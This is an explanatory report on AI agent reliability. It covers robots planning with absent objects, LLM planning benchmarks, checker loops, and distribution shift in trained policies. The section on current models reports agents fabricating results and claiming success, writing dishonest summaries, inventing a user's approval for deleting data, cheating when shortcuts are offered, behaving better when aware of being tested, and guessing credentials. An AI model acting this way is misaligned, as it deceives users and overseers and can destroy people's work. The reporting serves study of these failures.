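The judge, o4-mini, was not very accurate either. It gave the same score as human reviewers on 75.6% of a sample of 160 responses, and two alternative judges did only slightly better, at 76.9%. Its scores also changed in 15–18% of cases when the researchers reran it with more randomness. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash at 31% and GPT-4o at 34% is therefore too small to mean much. The finding that models often hallucinate when the goal is impossible is more reliable, because those rates are much higher than the others.

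### The missing washing machine

An impossible task can be more dangerous when the agent is a robot. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to put knives in a dishwasher when there isn't one. If its planner invents a dishwasher, the robot might put the knives in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall.

One study tested 12 models on 2,574 prompts based on two simulated homes, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contained a task and a list of the objects in the scene and their possible states. The model had to express the task as goals in linear temporal logic, a formal notation. A goal could concern one object, such as the washing machine being on, or a relation between two, such as the soap being inside the washing machine. In a full system, other software would work out the robot's movements from these goals.

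The researchers took ordinary prompts and made the task and the scene disagree in four ways:

- They added an absent object to the task. The robot had to put books on a shelf without bumping into a printer, but there was no printer.
- They removed a needed object from the scene, such as the books that the robot was supposed to put in a carton.
- They changed the names of objects in the scene, so that the task mentioned a bucket and the list had a pail.
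- They replaced all the objects in the scene with unrelated ones. The robot had to put a book on a shelf in a room containing only a scanner, a table and a floor.

The main measure, CHAIR, was originally used to check image captions. It is the percentage of objects mentioned in the output that are invented. If a plan mentions five objects and two are not in the scene, its rate is 40%. The table gives these rates for six of the models in VirtualHome.

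| Model | Original prompt | Absent object added | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | All needed objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
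| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |

Most of these models rarely invented objects when the task was possible. When every needed object was missing, Llama-3.3-70B's hallucination rate on the CHAIR measure rose from 1.5% to 37.6%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 0% to 6%. CHAIR understates how often a model names a missing object, because real objects in the same plan dilute the rate. POPE, a second measure, counts how many of the specific missing objects appear in the output. Llama scored 60% on POPE and Gemini scored 20%.

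These inventions are not all equally serious. In the task with the books, one model added the goal of not touching the printer, which is harmless if there is no printer. A model that writes "bucket" for "pail" has renamed a real object, not imagined a new one, though the wrong name would break software that needs exact names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest rate comes from renamed objects, so it looks safer if we count only missing objects.

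More reasoning did not reliably help. With its reasoning step turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate for completely missing objects fell from 36.0% to 18.4%, although its rate for renamed objects rose. The written reasoning of two smaller models suggests how reasoning can fail to help. One model wrote that the washing machine wasn't on the list, but that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it", and put it straight into the plan. A person might make the same inference, since people don't usually ask you to load a washing machine they don't own, but would then look for the machine.

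Chakraborty and colleagues also tried asking the models to correct themselves. Telling Gemma-2-9B that its answer was inconsistent with the scene reduced its hallucination rate for completely missing objects from 52.6% to 38.8%. Naming the invented objects reduced it only slightly more, to 38.2%, although this worked much better for added objects like the printer. Naming them also requires information from outside the model about what is in the room.

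### The robot that turns on the shower

A plan can be wrong without containing any invented objects, and CHAIR, which measures only invented objects, gives such a plan a perfect score. One model was asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had only a shower, and it set the goal of turning on the shower. Another was asked to pick up a cat and stroke it. Its response stated that there was no cat and gave a plan to pick up some clothes instead.

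Chakraborty and colleagues looked at the VirtualHome outputs that contained no hallucination and checked how often the models responded correctly to an impossible task, by refusing or returning an empty plan. When all the needed objects were missing, Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 74% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66% and Llama-3.3-70B only 19%. When just one needed object was missing, none of the five models did so more than about 20% of the time. A low hallucination rate is therefore poor evidence that a robot will refuse a task it can't do.

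The experiment only had the models write goals, and no robot carried them out. It also gave the models an accurate list of objects, which a real robot would have to compile from its camera images. In a small extra test, three models that can read images invented more objects when they saw a picture of the scene than when they read the list, and did best when they had both.

### Are current models better?

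All the models in these two studies are now out of date. More recent work has looked mainly at software agents, especially at fabricated results. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent whose download tool doesn't work. The agent makes up the contents of the file, saves them and tells the user that the download succeeded. Anyone who opened the file later would find what looked like real data.

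Research agents, which search for information and write long reports, have a similar problem. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes an analysis of about 1,000 reports by the AI team of the phone maker Oppo. Nearly 20% of the errors were invented content, including a claim that a fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years. (That is a fifth of the errors, not a fifth of the reports.)

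Anthropic's tests show large improvements during 2026. One kind of test asks a model to do something that needs a tool it doesn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating only 26.0% of the time. Earlier models often wrote a fake command and result, as if they had really used a database. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating 84.8% of the time, typically by explaining that it lacked the tool and suggesting an alternative.

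Newer models also report their finished work more honestly. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised its coding work dishonestly 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also searched its training records for runs in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. In the training tasks the models shared, the share of such runs fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The search flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher, but it applied the same standard to each model.

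In about 4,100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to misrepresent files, tool results or users' messages, or to claim falsely that it had finished. Anthropic reports that the less capable Sonnet 5 also improved markedly on hallucination. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Those flags include misbehaviour other than fabricating results, so they are weaker evidence on this question.

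None of these tests repeats the experiments with frozen snapshots or missing household objects, so they don't show how far those rates have fallen. But fabricated tool results and false reports have dropped far enough to show that the problem has shrunk, at least for software agents in the situations that developers test.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. In one case, the newer Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for an operation that would delete data, and it made up a quotation from the user giving that approval. A single invented approval can be enough to lose someone's work, though Anthropic found this kind of circumvention in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

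Some early evidence also suggests that false reports are getting harder to spot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. It cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought some of the 10% were grading errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On closer inspection, peralice found numbers in the descriptions that differed from those in the code. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

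Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In one of peralice's tasks, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it usually improves behaviour, audits will overstate how well agents behave in real work.

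Agents still have trouble reporting that they can't do a task. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, but no password. Every model tried to guess or find credentials in every run. A guessed password is not necessarily a hallucination, because the model may be treating it as a guess, but the model still acts instead of reporting the problem, much like an agent that turns on the shower when there is no washing machine. Anthropic traced the behaviour partly to its own training, where some tasks also lacked a password and rewarded models for getting past the login screen. After an audit, it temporarily removed about half of its computer-use training environments from future runs because they encouraged cheating or left openings for it.

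## Can language models plan, and can an outside checker catch their mistakes?

If someone writes down what is in a room, what each action requires and what it changes, a computer can work out that turning on the shower won't wash the clothes. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI, write such descriptions and use them to find and check plans. Their tests give the clearest evidence on whether language models can plan, and their checking programs could stop a bad plan before an agent carries it out.

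### Three blocks on a table

The standard language for these descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. In Blocksworld, a favourite test, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. This problem starts with three blocks on the table and asks for a tower with a on b and b on c:

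```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (handempty) (clear a) (on-table a)
       (clear b) (on-table b) (clear c) (on-table c))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

The domain file has four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The first looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (handempty))
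  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The hand can pick up a block only if the block is on the table with nothing on top of it and the hand is empty. In general, if $s$ is the set of facts that are true now, an action $a$ is possible when all its preconditions are in $s$. It then produces a new set of facts,

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

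where $\text{del}(a)$ is the set of facts the action makes false and $\text{add}(a)$ is the set it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is possible at the moment it comes up and the goal is true at the end.

A valid plan is to pick up b, stack it on c, pick up a and stack it on b. Stacking a on b first doesn't work, because b is then no longer clear and the hand can't pick it up. Achieving one half of the goal has blocked the other half, and this kind of interference makes planning difficult.

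Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A program called VAL goes through the actions in order, updates the facts and reports the first action whose preconditions fail. It would catch a slip in an example from *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026). The example starts with the same three blocks, and the goal is only to have block a on block b. The plan given is a single step, stacking a on b, but the hand has to pick up block a first.

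A planner is sound if every plan it produces is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models guarantee neither property. Classical planners, which search systematically through possible actions, can guarantee both, though in practice they may run out of time or memory.

### The case that language models can't plan

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University began testing language models on planning problems in 2022. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam (2022) pointed out that most claims about models' planning ability rested on common-sense tasks, where a model might be retrieving a familiar answer. The PlanBench test set that the group used most has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the words for the actions and facts but is otherwise identical. A classical planner does equally well on both.

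GPT-4 solved about 34% of the ordinary problems and at most 4% of those with disguised wording. When the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back, it still solved only 10% of them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) concluded that language models were retrieving approximate plans from memory. They also argued that a model spends the same time on each word it writes, however hard the question is, so it can't be doing the search that a hard problem needs.

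Kambhampati and colleagues suggested that other researchers had been more optimistic because a model's plan can look excellent when nobody executes it. In a wedding plan, for example, two steps may conflict without anyone noticing. They similarly objected that the household tests of the ReAct agent mostly involved one goal at a time, so there was little to interfere with that goal.

The argument about time is weaker for a model that can write more before it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which wrote a long private chain of thought before answering and could make it longer for harder problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. When they replaced the names with random strings, it still solved 37.3%.

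The researchers remained sceptical, with some reason. On larger Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. When the researchers made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, the model labelled 27 of them impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

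### Level with the best planners

The next generation of models did far better on a much harder test. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A 2026 revision added newer models. The tasks included running an elevator, making sandwiches for children with allergies and pushing boxes around a grid. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

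The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in place of every name. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a standard older planner.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
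| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The general claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu, but it is better described as level with the best planners than ahead of them, because the gap between the two varied greatly by domain. Gemini solved 44 of the sandwich tasks to the planner's 23, but only 16 of the planetary rover tasks to the planner's 31. The language models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern many times.

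Renaming the elements of a planning task still lowers scores, but much less than it used to. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6% of its solved tasks and GPT-5 about 26%. Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But its total fell by seven tasks in those four domains and by seven in the four it never recognised, which suggests that memories of the recognised domains don't explain its score.

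*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) still describes the models' planning as knowledge of the world that collapses when someone changes the names. It cites earlier work from Kambhampati's group, which was right about the models of its time, but a 6% drop is too small to call a collapse.

The result is limited because any valid plan counted, however roundabout, and classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task demands the shortest plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) starts from the premise that the leading models match classical planners on standard tasks, and examines the quality of their plans. DeepSeek-R1 also needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, while a classical planner needs one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and usually finishes within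 seconds.

For an agent, the lack of a guarantee that a language model's plan will work matters most. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, whereas a language model can return one that looks complete but doesn't work.

### Why a later study found a large drop

In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues published results that seem to contradict this. They took 40 small Blocksworld problems and replaced the names in stages. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with every name replaced, and the model never declined to answer.

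Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model that was already two years old, and limited its answers to 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned for longer when the names were meaningless, and it sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 tokens on a single task. Qwen's limit left no room for reasoning that long, so its drop is weak evidence of how the leading models would perform, and Debnath and colleagues explicitly make no claim about them. Both studies found that familiar names help a language model to plan, and the better reasoning models in Corrêa and colleagues' tests depended on them less.

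Even for Qwen, the size of the drop is uncertain. In a separate test with different problems, Qwen solved 30.0% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35.0% of disguised ones. The staged test is better evidence because it disguised the same problems each time, but its sample of 40 problems is small.

The absence of refusals is also weaker evidence against the model than it seems. The prompt let the model decline only by declaring a problem unsolvable, which would have been wrong because every problem had a solution.

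### Agents that act without looking

Corrêa and colleagues asked for a whole plan at once, but most agents choose one action at a time. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared the two approaches. The researchers described 50 tasks in ordinary English, including assigning patients to hospital beds, and used a hidden PDDL model to check every action. They deliberately chose older models with no training in long reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

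The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the models wrote complete plans. The best agent using the same models solved only 40%, even though the agents could also inspect the current situation at any time and could have written a full plan before acting. They inspected the situation before only 7% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. About two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold. The researchers treated such errors as fatal because a real agent might not be able to undo them.

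The experiment also included ten impossible tasks, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck had gone. Across all set-ups, the models recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They gave up on only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. Household planners show the same bias towards trying when they write goals that involve a washing machine that isn't there. Models trained for long reasoning may do better, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

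In one set-up, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action and could reject it, but this didn't help. Illegal actions ended almost as many attempts as before, and more attempts ran out of turns because each rejection used up a turn. The reviewer saw only the same history as the agent, so it had no independent way to find out what was true.

### Propose, check, return the error, repeat

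Kambhampati and colleagues had proposed a different kind of reviewer. Their design, LLM-Modulo, pairs a language model with a checker that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It works in a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. A checker such as VAL tests the plan against the PDDL description.
3. If the plan fails, the software adds the error to the model's next prompt.
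4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until one passes or the allowed rounds run out.

In the three-block problem, suppose the model proposes putting a on b first. VAL reports that the third action, picking up b, fails because b is not clear. The model can use this report to revise the plan and move b before a. A simpler checker might report only that the plan failed, without identifying the step or the cause.

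The design allows several checkers. Kambhampati and colleagues call those that test correctness hard critics, and a plan must pass all of them. For a travel plan, one hard critic might add up the prices and compare the total with the budget. Soft critics assess things like style or a user's preferences, and these can be language models because a mistake there doesn't make the plan invalid.

The combined system is sound if its hard critics are sound, however unreliable the model is. Its completeness depends on the model eventually proposing a valid plan. In GPT-4-era tests with up to 15 rounds of feedback, the loop solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only about 10% of Mystery problems, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan for them.

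A better model makes the loop much more useful. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, ran o1-preview with an outside checker. On Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, its success rate rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds, while the cost rose from $52 to $139. On Sokoban, its success rate rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. A cheap model with a checker can also match an expensive model working alone. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini with a checker scored 97% for $2.48, compared with 94% for $2.70 from o1-mini alone.

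Anyone who has a complete PDDL description could give it to a classical planner and skip the language model. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that this is far more efficient when a planner can handle the problem. They defend the loop for problems that no single planner covers, such as planning a trip with a budget, a timetable and a wish for varied sights, where separate checks are easier to write than one solver.

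The same kind of checker could also run inside an agent's cycle of thought, action and observation. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend testing each action just before the agent takes it, so that an illegal action triggers an error message instead of causing an accident. They did not test whether agents would then recover or just propose another illegal action.

### When the description is wrong

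VAL checks a plan only against a description of the world. If a cup is standing on block b and the problem file omits it, VAL will approve a plan that has the robot put block a on block b, and the robot may knock the cup off.

Someone therefore has to write an accurate description, and developers increasingly give that job to language models too. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), a model writes PDDL from what an agent has observed so far. In one case, the model included a wine bottle in a cabinet, although the agent had never seen one and the prompt said to include only what was visible. The planning software found a plan, which then failed in the simulator. Using a checkable format had moved the hallucination from the plan to the description, where the plan checker couldn't detect it.

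In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how common such errors were. They had GPT-4o translate English descriptions into PDDL problem files and compared the results with correct versions, allowing for different ways of writing the same problem. Of the GPT-4o files, 96.1% were readable PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the task described in English. For roughly 70% of the files, a planner would therefore have found a valid plan for the wrong problem.

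GPT-4o is old, and current models probably translate better, but the gap hasn't closed. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that checks the problem file as well as the plan. The loop tests whether the file fits the domain, whether a planner can solve it and whether VAL accepts the plan. A language model then compares the file with the original text. Files produced with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often passed all these tests but matched the reference files less consistently. Some mismatches may be harmless, because one of the paper's comparisons can reject a correct file that states the goal differently.

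The most important step here is the comparison with the original text, which again relies on a language model's judgement. In *Text2World* (2025), a model judging whether PDDL domains contained errors of meaning was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Newer models may do better, but their judgements still aren't guaranteed to be correct. It is safer to have a person check the domain file once, since the rules for moving blocks or assigning beds stay the same from task to task. The starting facts change every time, and a robot has to get them from its cameras.

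### Justified but not explained

Passing the check justifies a plan in the strict sense, because it proves that the plan reaches the stated goal if the description of the planning problem is accurate. The proof doesn't depend on how the model produced the plan, so a hospital could accept a machine-checked plan for moving patients between beds without knowing how the model arrived at it.

For the same reason, the check doesn't explain why the model proposed a plan, or why the agent chose one valid plan over another. VAL can show exactly why a plan fails, for example because b is not clear at the third step.

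A model's own reasons for its plan are a poor substitute for an outside checker such as VAL. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that o1-preview sometimes defended wrong plans with what they called "creative, but nonsensical" arguments. In one case it claimed to have solved an impossible problem because part of the goal had been true at some point during the plan. In another it claimed that block a was on block c because a was on b and b was on c. A person reading quickly might accept either argument, but neither affects VAL's result, because VAL checks only the actions.

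The justification also covers only what someone wrote into the PDDL. If the domain file doesn't require a customer's approval before a purchase, a plan that skips the approval is still valid. If an agent had misread Smith's shopping list and written a goal of 72 eggs, a plan to put four cartons in his cart would have passed.

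## Why do trained agents fail in situations they have not met, and can they notice?

A program can check a plan for stacking blocks because someone has written down what each action does. The networks that control a robot's arm or a video game character usually have no such description. They learn from practice or from recorded examples, and they often fail in situations their training didn't include. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it encounters in use.

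*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by which part of the agent's world has changed. Suppose a robot has learned to clear the table in one kitchen. If someone moves the table, the starting situation $p(s_0)$ has changed. If the new plates are slippery, the dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ have changed, because the same grip now has a different result. If someone knocks the robot's camera, only the observations $p(o \mid s)$ have changed. If the owner now wants the glasses left out, the reward $p(r \mid s, a, s')$ has changed.

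### Running past the coin

These shifts are hard to prepare for because training can't separate two rules that agree on all the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The game generates many levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. During training, though, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

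The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

In the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same points. Training adjusts the network only according to those points, so it does not steer the network toward the rule the researchers intended. The network learns whichever rule is easier for it, and running right appears to be easier than looking for a coin.

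Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Their definition compares two probabilities of a run $\tau$. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and the second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is averaged over policies that nobody has optimised for anything. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and yet, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A robot that freezes in a strange kitchen does not meet the second condition, and it is less dangerous than one that skilfully puts things in the wrong place.

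Whether an agent's behavior is wrong here depends on what the designers meant. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had not settled whether the goal was lines or yellow things, so the choice was a mistake only if the designers meant lines.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so more often helped more. These levels distinguish getting the coin from running right, which no longer always earns the points. Such a small change isn't always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position within one corner, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the area was quite large. Someone also has to realise that the position matters.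 The coin agent had already trained on a great variety of levels, but this didn't help because the coin's position never varied.

### Moving a robot's camera

The same difficulty arises in vision-language-action models, which usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time, but the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference.

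Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made 10,030 altered versions of the tasks. They changed the object layout, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the amount of image noise. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, solved 76.5% of the original tasks but only 15.6% of the altered ones. It solved 0.8% of the tasks in which the camera's viewpoint was changed.

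Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but some camera positions were twice as far away as the original, and others were 15 to 75 degrees to the side. A newer version, OpenVLA-OFT, still solved 56.4% of the tasks with a moved camera. It has a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes little when the main camera moves. Without the wrist camera, it solved 10.4% of them.

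The models also seemed to have learned where things usually are. Several coped well with extra clutter on the table but did much worse when the target object had moved. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and it did about as well as with the normal one on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to reach for the soup anyway. They concluded that models tend to ignore their instructions.

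Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported even odder behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they took away the salad dressing, the robot closed its gripper on the empty air where the bottle normally stood. The robot still fetched the dressing when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". When they moved objects or asked for slightly different tasks, models that had scored above 90% dropped to nearly zero. Like the planner that assumed there must be a washing machine, the robot acted on an object that wasn't there, but it wrote nothing down that would reveal the error.

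### The instruction that never arrived

Part of the LIBERO-PRO result came from a software fault. In September 2026, Chen, Hou and colleagues explained in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the published code stored each changed instruction inside a task file but read the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the old one. The robot therefore received the original instruction while the simulator scored it on the new one, so it could be told to fetch the soup and then fail for not fetching the sauce. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the fault.

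Chen and colleagues corrected it and retested two newer models, Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$ and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Test | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 96 | 93 |
| Instruction reworded | 96 | 92 |
| Object's appearance changed | 87 | 77 |
| Objects swapped | 27 | 1 |
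| Different task requested | 26 | 20 |

Both models did well on tests that reworded an instruction or repainted a bowl, where the old movement is usually still correct. They did badly when two objects were swapped or a different task was requested, because these changes call for a new movement. An average over all the tests would have hidden this difference. Scores on the tests that requested a different task are low but well above zero, so the original claim of total collapse was too strong for these models.

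The fault did not affect the tests in which Zhou and colleagues moved objects, or the robot's attempt to grasp a missing bottle. But if the "xxx" instruction went through the same code, it never reached the robot either. The blank instructions in LIBERO-Plus are better evidence that a robot can sometimes perform a task without its instruction.

The correction also changes how some 2026 results look. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a new training method and reported an average of 27% on the tests with swapped objects and different tasks, compared with 11% for $\pi_{0.5}$. In that comparison, $\pi_{0.5}$ solved at most 1% of the different tasks in any group, as expected if it had not received the new instructions. Its corrected scores average about 26% over the same tests, so most of the new method's lead seems to disappear. This comparison is rough because the two sets of results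 also disagree about one group of swapped-object tests, where the fault made no difference.

### Replaying a familiar movement

If these policies ignored language, a robot given a different instruction would still do its original task. To see what the robot did, Chen and colleagues classified 381 runs of $\pi_{0.5}$ on altered tasks. In 52% of runs, the robot carried out the original task. In another 15% it carried out a different task from its training that nobody had asked for, and in about 1% it combined parts of several. It did what the altered task required, or came close, in 27%. It flailed without recognisable purpose in only 4%.

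The instruction did have an effect, because the robot sometimes performed another training task when the instruction changed. It did so in 21 of 30 runs in one set of tests that changed several parts of the instruction at once. The robot also used its camera. In nine further runs, the researchers put a different object where the requested one usually stood and then shifted it by 10 centimetres. Every time, the arm followed the object to its new position and picked up the wrong object.

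Chen and colleagues argue that the instruction retrieves a stored movement, which the camera images then adjust. They contrast this with a policy that works out what the instruction refers to:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}} = \pi(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))), \qquad \pi_{\text{lookup}} = \pi(a \mid k(\ell))$$

Here $r(\ell)$ is the object or place that the instruction $\ell$ refers to, and $g$ locates it in the scene $s$. In the second formula, $k(\ell)$ is the training instruction most similar to $\ell$. If each instruction always came with nearly the same movement in the demonstrations, both policies fit them equally well, like the two rules in CoinRun.

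The evidence for this account is fairly good. A second person classified 117 of the runs and agreed with the first in 91% of them about whether the robot was replaying a familiar movement. The researchers also replaced the network's internal state with the state for a different task. The arm then finished nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. It never completed the other task, so the replacement redirected the arm but did not fully control it.

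As in CoinRun, more varied training helped. Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different reaches. With objects in new positions, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts after training on one layout and in 30 after training on four. Training on matching pairs of demonstrations, with the same instruction but different movements, raised this to 35. Adding more of the original demonstrations was not enough. In simulation, going from a quarter of them to all of them still left success on swapped objects and different tasks at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks.

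The robot learns only the distinctions that the new demonstrations contain. In one group of tasks, every training instruction mentioned a bowl. After the extra training, the robot was much better at following instructions that gave a new destination, but it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object. The variation must also be visible to the camera. An early attempt mirrored each scene from front to back, which changed the correct movement but hardly changed the camera's view, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

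### How good are robots now?

OpenVLA's 15.6% is no longer typical. Fei and colleagues reached 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus by training a model on more than 20,000 extra demonstrations with varied scenes. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose reached only 30.3%. The 79.5% partly reflects training on the same kinds of change that the test uses.

*Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that solved 77.3% of all 10,030 tasks after training only on the original ones. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to predict features of what the robot will see next as well as how to move. It solved 81.1% of a sample of 1,506 tasks, and 80.8% of the tasks in which the camera had been moved, a hundred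 times OpenVLA's rate.

The gap has narrowed, but Yu and colleagues' model still fails about 3% of the original tasks and 19% of the altered ones. Progress is slower when the robot needs a new movement. Using the matched pairs, Chen and colleagues raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on swapped objects from 36% to 59% in simulation, but on different tasks only from 21% to 28%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because this comparison used a different training set-up. Language models that plan now cope much better with disguised problems than these robots do with requests for a different task.

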